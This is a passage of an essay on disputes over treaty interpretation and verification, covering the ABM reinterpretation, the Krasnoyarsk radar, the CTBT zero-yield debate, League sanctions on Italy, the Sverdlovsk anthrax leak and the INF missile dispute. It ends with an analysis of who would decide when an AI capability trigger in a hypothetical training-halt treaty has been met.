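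Nunn, a Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, published his findings in March 1987. He examined what the American negotiators thought they had agreed, what the Nixon administration had told the Senate, and how both governments had treated the text since. He concluded that Sofaer was wrong on all three, as the Los Angeles Times' *ABM Treaty Mischief Earns Reaganites Another Rap* recounts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says*, Sofaer admitted that his review of the Senate record had been "incomplete", and Nunn acknowledged "some ambiguities" in the negotiating record. Sofaer's fuller study in May again supported the broad reading.

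Nunn's three kinds of evidence do not carry equal weight under the common rules of interpretation. What American officials told American senators is one party's account of the deal, and it would matter more in a US court than in an international one. The parties' shared practice matters more, and the Los Angeles Times article *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* reports that both sides had kept to the narrow reading for 15 years. But that record is weaker evidence than it seems, because for most of those years neither government had a space laser developed enough to be worth testing.

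Unlike any foreign critic, Nunn could help restrict the money the administration needed for tests. His committee wrote the narrow reading into its defence bill, and Congress later limited spending to tests that complied with it. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee also rejected the claim that a president could reinterpret the treaty alone. The committee warned in a 106-page report that the dispute could affect a coming treaty on intermediate-range missiles, according to Northern Star's *Report opposes treaty reinterpretation to allow for expanded ‘Star Wars’ testing*.

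When the Senate approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in May 1988, it attached a condition requiring the United States to interpret the treaty as the president and the Senate had both understood it at the time. A later president would need the consent of the Senate, or of Congress through a statute, to adopt a different reading. The condition formally covered only the INF Treaty, and Reagan denied that it could alter his constitutional powers.

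*U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation* (Malamud, 1993) reported that the Clinton administration had returned to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty in a July 1993 letter to Senator Claiborne Pell. When the administration wanted to build defences against shorter-range missiles, it sought agreement in the Standing Consultative Commission on a line between those and the defences the treaty limited (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). The United States left the treaty in 2002 under its withdrawal clause.

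Among the possible restraints on the broad reading, the evidence is strongest for Congress's control of money. The allies' complaints probably helped to produce the 1985 compromise, but the allies could not cut off funds. It helped everyone that the programme did not yet need the tests that the broad reading would have allowed. The administration's own legal adviser, Sofaer, favoured the broad reading, so the law worked indirectly, through the Senate. Nunn used it as a standard for judging Sofaer's work, and senators who liked missile defence could cite it as a reason to vote against the reinterpretation.

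The episode supports the view that interpretation is a shared practice, although the most influential interpreters were members of the US Congress, who voted on the budget. It is poor evidence about governments that face no independent legislature. It also does not show that the broad reading was wrong, since no court ruled on it and Nunn conceded the ambiguities.

The narrow reading was not very strict either. In 1987 the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that "component" and "development" were still not precisely defined, and that the administration had been reading them permissively. It suggested tying the limits to measurable criteria, such as whether a laser's mirror was more than two metres across.

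### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

During the same years, Washington accused Moscow of a plainer breach. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward. Fredsakademiet's *Treaty Between the United States of* explains that a large radar in the interior could help guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory.

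The Soviet government replied that the station would track objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The rule on location was clear, but whether it applied depended on the radar's purpose, which outsiders could only infer from its size, its design and the direction it faced.

Soviet officials knew that the radar violated the ABM Treaty. Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party arms control official, wrote in an internal note on 24 December 1986 that it "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inward. The National Security Archive has published the note and another Soviet paper, *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, which contains a counter-charge about a new American radar at Thule in Greenland. The United States defended the Thule radar as a modernisation of one that predated the treaty.

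At a review of the ABM Treaty in August 1988, the Americans insisted that the Soviet radar station be demolished. They said that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until it was and that they might declare a material breach, according to Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Moscow offered to turn the station into a space research centre, and later to let an international staff run it, but neither offer settled the dispute. The ambassador quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the radar had become "very much a matter of 'face'".

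In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to President Bush that the Soviet Union would dismantle the station unconditionally. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the American Secretary of State that it was an early-warning radar whose location had been chosen for convenience and to save money, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019). On 23 October Shevardnadze publicly admitted that the station was "an open violation" (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Demolition began the following spring to try to clear the way for a strategic arms treaty, according to Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

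Katayev's note is rare evidence of how a government reads a treaty when it expects no outsider to see the result. He applied the article just as the American critics did and reached the same answer, as the shared-practice view predicts for a clear text. But the Soviet government defended the radar for almost three more years, and gave way when it wanted a new treaty that the Americans would not otherwise sign.

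Gross's account fits this case better than the shared-practice view does. Moscow's stated reading never settled the question, and the American claim remained open until it became useful in a bargain. The claim was more credible because prominent American supporters of the treaty, including its chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, agreed with it. The confession is a poor basis for generalising, though, because governments that never confess do not publish notes like Katayev's.

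### A ban on nuclear explosions without a definition

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but its negotiators deliberately left "explosion" undefined. The five recognised nuclear powers hoped to agree among themselves on which activities remained lawful and have the conference chairman read their understanding into the record. A 1995 paper in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists described the legal status of such a statement as unclear.

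The nuclear powers disagreed over hydronuclear experiments, in which a chain reaction starts in a weapon's core but releases very little energy, sometimes only as much as a few pounds of explosive. Weapon designers can use them to check that a warhead will not go off in an accident. The United States wanted to allow tests that released as much energy as up to four pounds (1.8 kilograms) of explosive. China feared that it lacked the technology for such experiments and wanted to ban any weapon test that released nuclear energy, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

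China would not accept a nuclear test ban treaty that counted yields of up to four pounds of TNT as zero. According to the Acronym Institute, France dropped its own demand for a threshold on 10 August 1995 and accepted a complete ban, and a day later President Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban".

Zero yield still allows some atoms to split. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) quotes the State Department's definition, which rules out any test with "a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction of any kind". In a supercritical reaction, each splitting atom causes on average more than one other to split, so the reaction grows, while in a subcritical experiment it dies away. The United States had carried out 34 subcritical experiments by May 2024 and considers all of them lawful.

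Signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty may not all draw the line at zero yield. In 2019 a group of eminent persons who support the treaty stated that all signatories share the zero-yield understanding (CTBTO (2019)). But the Congressional Research Service cites a National Academies report according to which Russia and China may regard some hydronuclear experiments as permitted. China's earlier demand for the strictest rule is only weak evidence against this, because China feared at the time that it could not do the experiments.

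### Why very small tests are hard to detect

The test-ban organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, has 307 certified facilities that monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The CTBTO (2026) says they can identify a nuclear test with a yield of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. A four-pound yield is roughly 280,000 times smaller.

A tester can also muffle a larger explosion by setting it off in a big underground cavity, a method called decoupling. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that the best result on record, in a salt dome, reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70. In hard rock like that at Lop Nur, China's test site, the factor is about 20 to 40, so a 300-tonne explosion would look like one of about 8 to 15 tonnes.

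Seismologists do better at old test sites, where they can compare a new signal with recordings of past explosions and may detect a blast of a few tonnes. But detecting a tremor is easier than establishing its cause. The treaty provides for on-site inspections to do that, and about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an inspection exercise in Namibia in November 2026, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

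Nobody can order a real inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) yet, because it enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. Nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until then, signatories must respect the treaty's central purpose, as the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* explains, but the procedures for checking that they do are unavailable.

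### The accusations against Russia and China

Since 2019 the State Department has reported that Russia conducted weapons experiments with more than zero yield. Russia denies it. The Russian news agency TASS adds that the CTBTO confirmed Russia's compliance, but the CTBTO's monitoring network cannot identify a blast of 100 tonnes, so it cannot rule out one of a few kilograms.

Russia's denial of nuclear testing is limited evidence against the US allegation, because the meaning of "nuclear test" is in dispute. If Russia believes that hydronuclear experiments are not nuclear explosions, it can sincerely deny testing while doing exactly what the United States alleges. No public evidence establishes that Russia believes this.

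The State Department had also voiced concerns about China in 2019, without concluding that China had violated the ban. The US position changed after October 2025, when President Trump said the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, explained the phrase to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, alleged that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said the Chinese army had used decoupling to hide its tests "because it recognized these tests violate test ban commitments".

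That last claim concerns the meaning of the treaty as well as the facts. If China hid a test because it thought the test unlawful, the two governments read the treaty the same way and China is cheating. But armies also hide lawful weapons work, so concealment would not prove what China thought the treaty required. A test with a yield in the hundreds of tons would be an explosion on any reading seriously defended since 1996, so the dispute over a test of that size is about what happened. The dispute could be about the treaty's wording only if the test were far smaller.

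According to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira's *Nuclear Testing* (2026), the American official Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, which he called a "probable explosion" inconsistent with an earthquake or mining. The CTBTO replied that its network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, far too weak for it to assess their cause with confidence. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found a signal that could fit either an explosion or an earthquake, and could neither confirm nor refute the charge. China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for American testing. In October 2026, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the group's head still described the American claims as lacking independent confirmation.

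Yeaw also said in February that the United States was ready to respond with low-yield tests (AFP, *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges*, 2026). This is the same problem as the faulty gauge, with much higher stakes. If the 2020 tremor was an earthquake, the United States would be testing in response to a violation that never happened, and no one could authoritatively establish the mistake.

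Congress could still refuse to fund nuclear tests, but it would be a less certain check than it was in the 1980s. Its 1992 law barred American tests after September 1996 unless a foreign state tested, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since then.

The dispute fits Gross's description of a controversy that may stay open for a very long time. It is a problem for the shared-practice view, because almost every government professes the same understanding but nobody can check whether conduct matches it. Lauterpacht's impartial judge would not be enough either, since a court would have only the same two faint tremors as evidence unless inspectors were allowed in. The public evidence cannot establish whether China tested in 2020, or whether Russia is breaking the American rule or following a looser one of its own.

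Governments have started working on the evidence instead of the definition. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the experiment to the accusation against China.

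In October CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reported that the two governments were also privately discussing visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China had raised first. Such visits would not reveal what shook the ground near Lop Nur in 2020. The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to agree on ways to check activity at the test sites themselves. They could do this before the treaty enters into force and without first agreeing on what counts as an explosion.

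## Treaties whose parties disagreed about what had happened

Governments could agree on what counts as a nuclear explosion and still not know what shook the ground near Lop Nur in 2020. Disputes about what happened have also arisen under treaties with much clearer rules. The Covenant of the League of Nations barred members from going to war before they had tried to settle a dispute peacefully. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons outright, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of missiles defined by their range in kilometres. All three left each party to judge for itself whether another had broken the rule.

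### The League leaves the finding to its members

Under Article 16 of the Covenant, a member that went to war in breach of its promises was deemed to have committed an act of war against all the other members. They had to cut off trade and finance with it at once. The article did not specify who would decide whether a member had gone to war in breach of its promises.

The League's Assembly debated in 1921 who should decide whether a breach had occurred. According to *Economic Sanctions and International Security*, a law review article from the mid-1920s, Edvard Beneš of Czechoslovakia argued that only the Council had authority to find a breach. Carlo Schanzer of Italy also thought it dangerous to let each state decide for itself when to begin a blockade. The Dutch and British delegates wanted governments to keep their freedom of judgement, and they won. Small countries had particular reason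 to worry about automatic duties because, as Sweden's government pointed out, a great power under blockade might occupy a smaller neighbour to protect its economic interests.

The Assembly adopted nineteen resolutions, which the Evening Post, a New Zealand newspaper, reprinted in *Economic Sanctions* (1935). The fourth leaves each member to judge for itself whether another has broken the Covenant. It adds that members who neglect their duties under Article 16 break the Covenant themselves. The Council could still give an opinion, send its reasons to every member and recommend a joint plan. The opinion would not bind a government that disagreed, but the other members would have the Council's reasons.

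### Italy's invasion of Ethiopia

The dispute between Italy and Ethiopia began with uncertainty about the facts. In December 1934 their troops fought at the wells of Walwal, near the border of Italian Somaliland. Each government accused the other of attacking and claimed Walwal as its own territory. Ethiopia placed it about a hundred kilometres inside its frontier, while Italy replied that the frontier had never been marked on the ground and that Italian troops had held the wells for years. In September 1935 arbitrators found neither government to blame for the clash.

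When Italy invaded a month later, there was much less to argue about. According to the League minutes in *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (Canada, Secretary of State for External Affairs, 1936), the Council asked six of its members to report on 5 October, and they did so within two days. They relied heavily on what Italy had published. The Italian high commissioner had announced that he had ordered his troops across the Mareb, a river that a 1900 treaty had made the frontier, and Italian communiqués described bombing raids on Adowa and Adigrat.

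Italy's delegate, Baron Aloisi, disputed how to characterise these events, not whether they had happened. He said that Ethiopia's persistent aggression had forced Italy to act in legitimate defence, a right he thought no treaty limited. He cited a resolution on self-protection the US Senate had adopted when it ratified the Kellogg-Briand Pact, and a reservation Britain had made when it joined. He also argued that a state which practised slavery could not claim equality with other members. The Council refused his request for one more day to consult Rome about the report. On 7 October, Ethiopia and the thirteen Council members not party to the dispute agreed that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant.

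The other members of the League then had to decide for themselves. Beneš, who had opposed this rule in 1921, was now president of the Assembly and had to apply it. He held no vote on the finding, because he needed each government's assent. Any delegation that disagreed could say so, and he took the silence of the rest as agreement. Austria and Hungary dissented, and Albania later refused to endorse sanctions. Austria cited its gratitude to Italy, and Albania cited its alliance with Italy, but neither denied that Italian troops had invaded.

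The members' next actions are stronger evidence of what they believed than their silence. By the end of January 1936, 52 of the 56 members other than Italy and Ethiopia had accepted an arms embargo, and 50 had brought it into force. Only Albania, Austria, Hungary and Paraguay had not accepted it. Forty-eight governments had stopped loans and credits to Italy, 44 had banned imports of Italian goods, and 47 had banned exports to Italy of a list of goods that included rubber, aluminium, tin and mules.

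Leaving the decision to each state also had practical advantages. In *The Consul at Geneva (Gilbert) to the Secretary of State*, a telegram of October 1935, the American consul explained that the committee coordinating the sanctions was formally a conference of states, not an organ of the League. Its members could therefore exclude Italy from its meetings, and Austria and Hungary could stay out of the sanctions without losing their place in the League.

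### What the sanctions left out

The list of banned exports covered iron ore and scrap iron but not iron, steel, coal or oil. The Spanish delegate complained that this made no sense, since Italy could buy finished steel abroad while its own foundry workers lost their jobs. His French colleague replied that an embargo on steel or oil would fail because League members did not control the supply, but that having to buy steel instead of making it would at least cost Italy more. In November the committee agreed in principle to add oil, coal, iron and steel once an embargo could be effective, but it never added them.

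In February 1936 a committee of experts estimated that a universal oil embargo would become fully effective in three to three and a half months. An embargo by League members alone would only make oil harder and more expensive for Italy to buy, but it could succeed if the United States, which was not in the League, held its exports to their normal pre-1935 level. Ristuccia, in *1935 sanctions against Italy*, examined Italian industrial records and concluded that Italy's industry would have survived a coal embargo as long as Germany kept supplying coal.

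Britain and France could have taken stronger measures, such as closing the Suez Canal to Italian troopships, but they feared war with Italy and wanted its help against Germany. In December 1935 they proposed a settlement that would have given Italy much of Ethiopia, but dropped it after a public outcry in Britain.

Italian troops took Addis Ababa in May 1936. On 4 July the Assembly passed a resolution that led to the end of sanctions, by 44 votes to 1 with four abstentions, according to *Sanctions to Be Dropped*, a newspaper report of that week. Ethiopia cast the vote against. The Assembly also refused Ethiopia a loan of £10 million. *End of Sanctions*, another report, says the coordinating committee found that participating countries had halved their imports from Italy and that Italy had lost an estimated half of its gold reserve. Poland had already dropped its sanctions, which angered the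 Spanish delegate, who warned against states annulling joint agreements on their own.

Members failed because the measures that might have stopped Italy were expensive or dangerous, and a binding ruling would not have changed that. The rule that each member decides for itself was not to blame, since about fifty governments reached the same finding within a week, faster than most courts could manage. But the rule did make it easier for members to act selectively. Aloisi asked why nobody had proposed sanctions against Japan over Manchuria, or during the recent war between Bolivia and Paraguay. He was not a disinterested critic, but Bolivia's delegate had a similar complaint. The delegate conceded that there had been doubts about who started the war with Paraguay, because the frontier was undefined, but thought Article 16 should have applied once Paraguay rejected the League's recommendations.

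### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 may not develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins for hostile use, but they may keep small quantities for peaceful work such as developing vaccines. The Convention created no inspectors. Article V requires the parties to consult each other about problems. Article VI allows a party that finds a breach to complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the other permanent members could veto an investigation.

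In April and May 1979 dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million that had a military microbiology facility. Reports reached the Western press early in 1980, and in March the United States asked the Soviet government for an explanation and made its suspicions public. Soviet officials said that the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. They called the matter an internal question of public health, outside the duty to consult.

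In the State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, from the papers for a White House meeting that March, an American intelligence committee found a high probability that the facility still had an active weapons programme. The State Department partly dissented, accepting that the accident involved stocks of biological weapons but seeing too little evidence of current production.

The CIA also consulted Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons. According to the National Security Archive, he was sceptical of the accident theory, partly because the intelligence rested mostly on second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. People kept dying for nearly two months, so American analysts thought there must have been two routes of infection. Outsiders had little chance to judge between these views because, as Meselson noted in an article written before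 the Soviet Union collapsed, the American evidence and the government's evaluation of it were still largely classified.

In 1988 two Soviet physicians came to the United States and described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 affecting the skin. Sixty-four people died, all of them intestinal cases. Meselson and several colleagues thought the account plausible but wanted more evidence. Hoffman (2010), who published internal Soviet documents, shows that during these years the Soviet leadership was debating how to cover up an illegal weapons programme in the face of American and British protests.

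### How scientists settled the cause

In May 1992 the Russian press quoted President Boris Yeltsin as saying the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979. He gave no details, and the head of his own disarmament committee later said he doubted that the infection had come from the facility. Independent scientists therefore still needed to investigate, and by then they could visit the region.

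*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) draws on visits in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team pieced the outbreak together from gravestones, interviews with relatives, notes on 42 autopsies that local pathologists had kept, and a list of 68 dead that the government had used to compensate families.

Several victims lived and worked far from the affected district but had attended military reserve classes there, starting on Monday 2 April and going home each evening. These men must have been infected in the daytime that week. The scientists then mapped the probable daytime locations of 66 patients, and 57 fell within a strip about four kilometres long that ran south from the military facility. Farther out, sheep and cattle had died in six villages along the same line, the most distant 50 kilometres away.

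Weather records from the city's airport were used to identify the date of exposure. Between the reservists' arrival and the first recorded illness, the wind blew along that line only on 2 April. For the rest of the month it came from that direction in fewer than 2 percent of readings. People fell ill over a period of nearly six weeks after a single day's exposure, so the long run of deaths did not need a second cause.

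Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped from the facility into the air. Their evidence is about as strong as it can be for an old event, and it persuaded a scientist who had doubted the American account. But the leak does not prove that the Soviet Union breached the Convention, which allows work on vaccines, and officials at the facility said they had been developing one. The best evidence of a breach is that Yeltsin's government admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in violation of the Convention.

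The United States was thus right about the central fact for twelve years but could not prove it, and it stayed in the Convention throughout. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information about their laboratories each year and to meet whenever one of them asked for consultations. They also negotiated for years over an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Since 2021 the State Department has again accused Russia of maintaining an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

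### Russia's complaint of 2022

Cuba was the first state to request a formal consultative meeting under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1997 it accused the United States of spraying crop-eating insects over the island from a plane, and the chairman reported that the parties could not reach a definite conclusion. Russia requested the next meeting in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine, alleging that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Its evidence included documents about American funding and a US patent for a drone that could release infected mosquitoes. The United States and Ukraine replied that the laboratories worked on public health and on securing dangerous germs.

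The parties met in Geneva in August and September 2022. They worked by consensus, so the accuser and the accused could each block a finding, and the meeting ended without one.

In October Russia became the first state to bring a complaint under Article VI. It asked the Security Council to set up a commission of all fifteen Council members to investigate. On 2 November Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal would have failed even with the nine votes it needed, because each of the three opponents had a veto.

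The vote established nothing about the laboratories. UN disarmament officials told the Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine but had no mandate or capacity to investigate. No independent evidence has since supported the Russian charge, which is a good reason to disbelieve it. But Ukraine could not use the Convention's procedures to disprove the charge, just as the United States could not have used them to prove its case about Sverdlovsk. A falsely accused state therefore has almost as much reason to want inspectors as one that suspects another state.

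### A missile with two ranges

The INF Treaty of 1987 had a much more precise rule. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles while each side's inspectors watched. The right to inspect expired in 2001. After that, the parties had only their own intelligence and a Special Verification Commission that could discuss complaints but not decide them.

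The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as how far it could fly before running out of fuel, so a short test flight did not show that a missile was legal. The treaty also let each side test ship-launched or air-launched missiles at any range from a fixed launcher on land.

In 2013 the United States privately told Russia that it suspected a violation, and in July 2014 it publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. It did not publicly name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017, by which time American officials said Russia had begun to deploy it. Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, gave the fullest account in November 2018. He said Russia had begun flight tests in the late 2000s and completed them by 2015. He said Russia had first flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test might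 have looked lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile of the forbidden range.

Russia first said that it did not know which missile the Americans meant. After the United States named the 9M729, Russia acknowledged the missile but said that it complied with the treaty. The foreign ministry said that Russia had tested it to its maximum range on 18 September 2017 and that it flew less than 480 kilometres. In January 2019, near Moscow, the defence ministry showed journalists and foreign officers a launch canister and a diagram, and gave the maximum range as 480 kilometres. The United States did not attend, on the ground that looking at a canister cannot show how far the missile flies.

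That objection was sound, but the American evidence was no easier for outsiders to check. The United States published no flight data, presumably to protect its sources. It shared intelligence with its NATO allies, and the Dutch government said it could confirm the violation from its own intelligence. In December 2018 all the NATO foreign ministers endorsed the charge. Allies have reasons to support each other, so the Dutch statement is stronger evidence than the joint one.

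Russia also made three charges of its own:

- The American missile-defence site in Romania used a launcher that could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States replied that the launcher there was not equipped to do so and had never fired one from land.
- American target missiles, used to test missile defences, resembled banned ballistic missiles. The treaty allowed such targets under certain conditions, which the United States said it had met.
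- Armed drones fitted the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. The United States replied that drones return to base and missiles do not.

The charges about targets and drones were mostly about the treaty's wording. The charge about Romania was also about what the launchers there could do, which inspectors might have been able to check. That charge looked somewhat stronger in August 2019, when the United States fired a cruise missile from a ground launcher of the same family sixteen days after the treaty ended.

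The Special Verification Commission met about the dispute in November 2016, for the first time in more than a decade, and again in December 2017. Neither meeting changed either side's position. In October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. On 2 February 2019 it suspended its obligations, citing a material breach, and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its obligations the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

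The best public evidence about the missile's range appeared six years later. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and a Ukrainian military source said that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If that is accurate, Russia's figure of 480 kilometres was false, unless Russia had greatly altered the missile after 2019. The evidence comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, but it matches what the United States had said since 2014.

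### What went with survival

| | Covenant: Italy's invasion | Biological Weapons Convention: Sverdlovsk | INF Treaty: the 9M729 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who determined what had happened | Each member, after an opinion from the Council | The United States and the Soviet Union separately, and later independent scientists | The United States and Russia separately, with NATO backing the United States |
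| Main evidence | Italy's own announcements | Secret intelligence, then autopsies, interviews and wind records | Secret intelligence and a Russian display |
| How long the dispute lasted | About a week | Twelve years until the admission, fourteen until the study | Six years, until the treaty ended |
| Whether the facts were settled | Yes, though Italy called the invasion self-defence | Yes, as to the leak | Not between the parties |
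| What became of the treaty | Members dropped sanctions in 1936, and the League dissolved in 1946 | Still in force, without inspectors | Ended in August 2019 |

In these cases, treaties did not last longer when the parties could establish the facts. The League members had the clearest evidence and agreed most quickly, but their system of sanctions collapsed within a year. The Biological Weapons Convention survived more than a decade in which nobody could prove who was right.

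A better explanation is what the accusing state stood to gain by leaving. President Nixon had given up biological weapons in 1969, before the Convention existed, because his advisers saw little military use for them. If the United States had left over Sverdlovsk, it would have regained the right to make weapons it did not want and released the Soviet Union from a promise that Moscow might one day keep. In 2018 American officials did want intermediate-range missiles, largely because China was building them and was not bound by any treaty against it. Russia's violation gave them a reason to leave that their allies could accept.

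How much a treaty demanded of the states that found a breach also mattered. Under the Covenant, they had to sacrifice trade and risk a war. The Biological Weapons Convention required almost nothing of them, so a government could believe the American accusation and carry on as before. This made the Convention easier to keep in force, but did little to deter the Soviet Union, which ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was a party.

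Three cases cannot show which of these features matters, because the treaties differ in so many ways, including the number of parties, the value of the banned weapons and the period. Almost any feature unique to the Biological Weapons Convention could explain its survival equally well. The three cases are also famous because the disputes went badly. Complaints settled quietly in a private commission leave much less for historians to count.

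A comparison within the INF dispute is somewhat more informative, because the treaty and the accusation stayed the same. The Obama administration found Russia in violation in 2014 but stayed in the treaty, and the Trump administration later left over the same missile. This suggests the accuser's policy mattered more than its proof, although Russia had begun to deploy the missile in the meantime, so the facts had changed as well as the government judging them.

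## Who decides that an AI capability trigger has been reached

The INF Treaty defined banned missiles by their range, and its parties still argued for six years about a single missile. An agreement to stop AI development at a dangerous level of ability would have no unit as clear as the kilometre for measuring that level. AI companies test their models constantly, but they disagree about which tests matter, and new models soon become too capable for the tests to measure.

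Suppose two states with leading AI companies sign a treaty with one operative sentence: "each party shall suspend training once a model can carry out most AI research without human direction." This is a halt condition, a treaty term that requires AI training or deployment to stop once a stated event or capability occurs, and the ability it describes is the capability trigger. Negotiators might well choose this trigger because a model that can do AI research can help build its own successor, perhaps faster than people can check the results. The treaty names no judge, and one state now has a model that may have met the trigger while the rival state watches.

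### What the sentence leaves open

Almost every word requires a judgement, and each state makes it for itself.

| Words | A reading that lets training continue | A reading that stops it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "suspend" | Pause until the state itself thinks it safe to resume | Stop until both parties agree to resume |
| "training" | Only the first and largest stage of training | Any later adjustment of the model as well |
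| "once" | When tests have confirmed the ability | When the ability exists, tested or not |
| "a model" | One released model working alone | Any model in the laboratory, or a team of copies with tools |
| "can" | Does it reliably and at a reasonable cost | Has done it at all, given enough computing power |
| "carry out" | Produce work as good as an expert's | Produce work that researchers can use |
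| "most" | Most of what drives progress | Most tasks, hours or lines of code |
| "AI research" | Choosing problems and having ideas | Also writing code and running experiments |
| "without human direction" | Nobody sets the goal or checks the result | Nobody steers between the assignment and the result |

It is also unclear whose model counts. If "a model" means any model anywhere, the rival state must stop training when the developing state's model meets the trigger, and both states must stop if a model from a company in a third country meets it first.

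Published figures already support opposite answers about whether the trigger has been reached. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. That is well over "most" if code is the measure. Google DeepMind also reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. A company can therefore be far past the trigger on one phrase and far short of it on another. OpenAI's chief scientist reportedly called his company's GPT-6 Astra the automated AI research intern he had wanted, according to the newsletter Latent Space, and interns do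 real research under someone else's direction.

The common rules of interpretation would help a little. The treaty's purpose is presumably to stop development while people can still control it, which counts against waiting until a model works with no human involved. But that purpose does not specify what share counts as "most". If the negotiators set a share, such as half of all working hours in AI research, someone would still have to count the hours inside each company. The two states could then accept the same count and disagree about whether an hour in which an engineer glanced at the output was an hour of human direction.

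### How doubt favours the developing state

The state developing the model can argue that it may continue training. Under the *Lotus* principle, limits on a state's freedom are not presumed, so a state may train AI models unless a rule forbids it. This treaty's limit applies only once a model meets the trigger, and nobody has shown that one has.

The argument is strongest on matters the treaty doesn't address. Suppose the developing state stops training but makes its existing model much more capable by giving it better tools and more computing power for each problem. The sentence mentions only training, so the rival state would have to find a rule against the improvement, as with the river that Northland diverted.

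*Lotus* helps much less with a vague word such as "most". In the San Juan river case, the International Court of Justice refused to read a treaty right narrowly just because it restricted sovereignty, so the rival state's reading of "most" starts with the same weight as that of the state developing the model. The *Lotus* judges also knew that the ships had collided and were resolving a doubt about the law, so their reasoning doesn't settle who has to prove that a model has crossed a threshold.

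The state developing the AI hardly needs that question settled, because without a court nobody can impose a burden of proof on it. The *Lac Lanoux* arbitrators also thought that a state need not stop an activity merely because another state objects. The developing state can therefore keep training for as long as the doubt lasts, even where *Lotus*, strictly speaking, does not support its position.

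A state that decides for itself whether its model has reached the trigger must still act in good faith. If its own scientists report that the model now runs whole research projects, the ministry must not cancel the next round of tests to avoid a clear answer, although a rival state would have trouble finding out if it did. If arbitrators later decide that the model met the trigger in March, the state has been in breach since March. They could order the state to delete the model, but its engineers would still know how to build another.

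The clause does not say that a state must stop when it is unclear whether the trigger has been reached. The rival state could argue that a treaty about catastrophic danger implies this rule, but the parties could have written it in, and judges may be reluctant to add it. In the Danube case, judges held that fear of an uncertain danger did not excuse Hungary from building its dam. The comparison is loose because Hungary wanted to escape a duty, while the rival state wants to enforce one.

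### Two honest states with imperfect tests

Even if the two states agreed on every word, they could reach different findings without either one cheating. A simple model gives a rough idea of how often this would happen.
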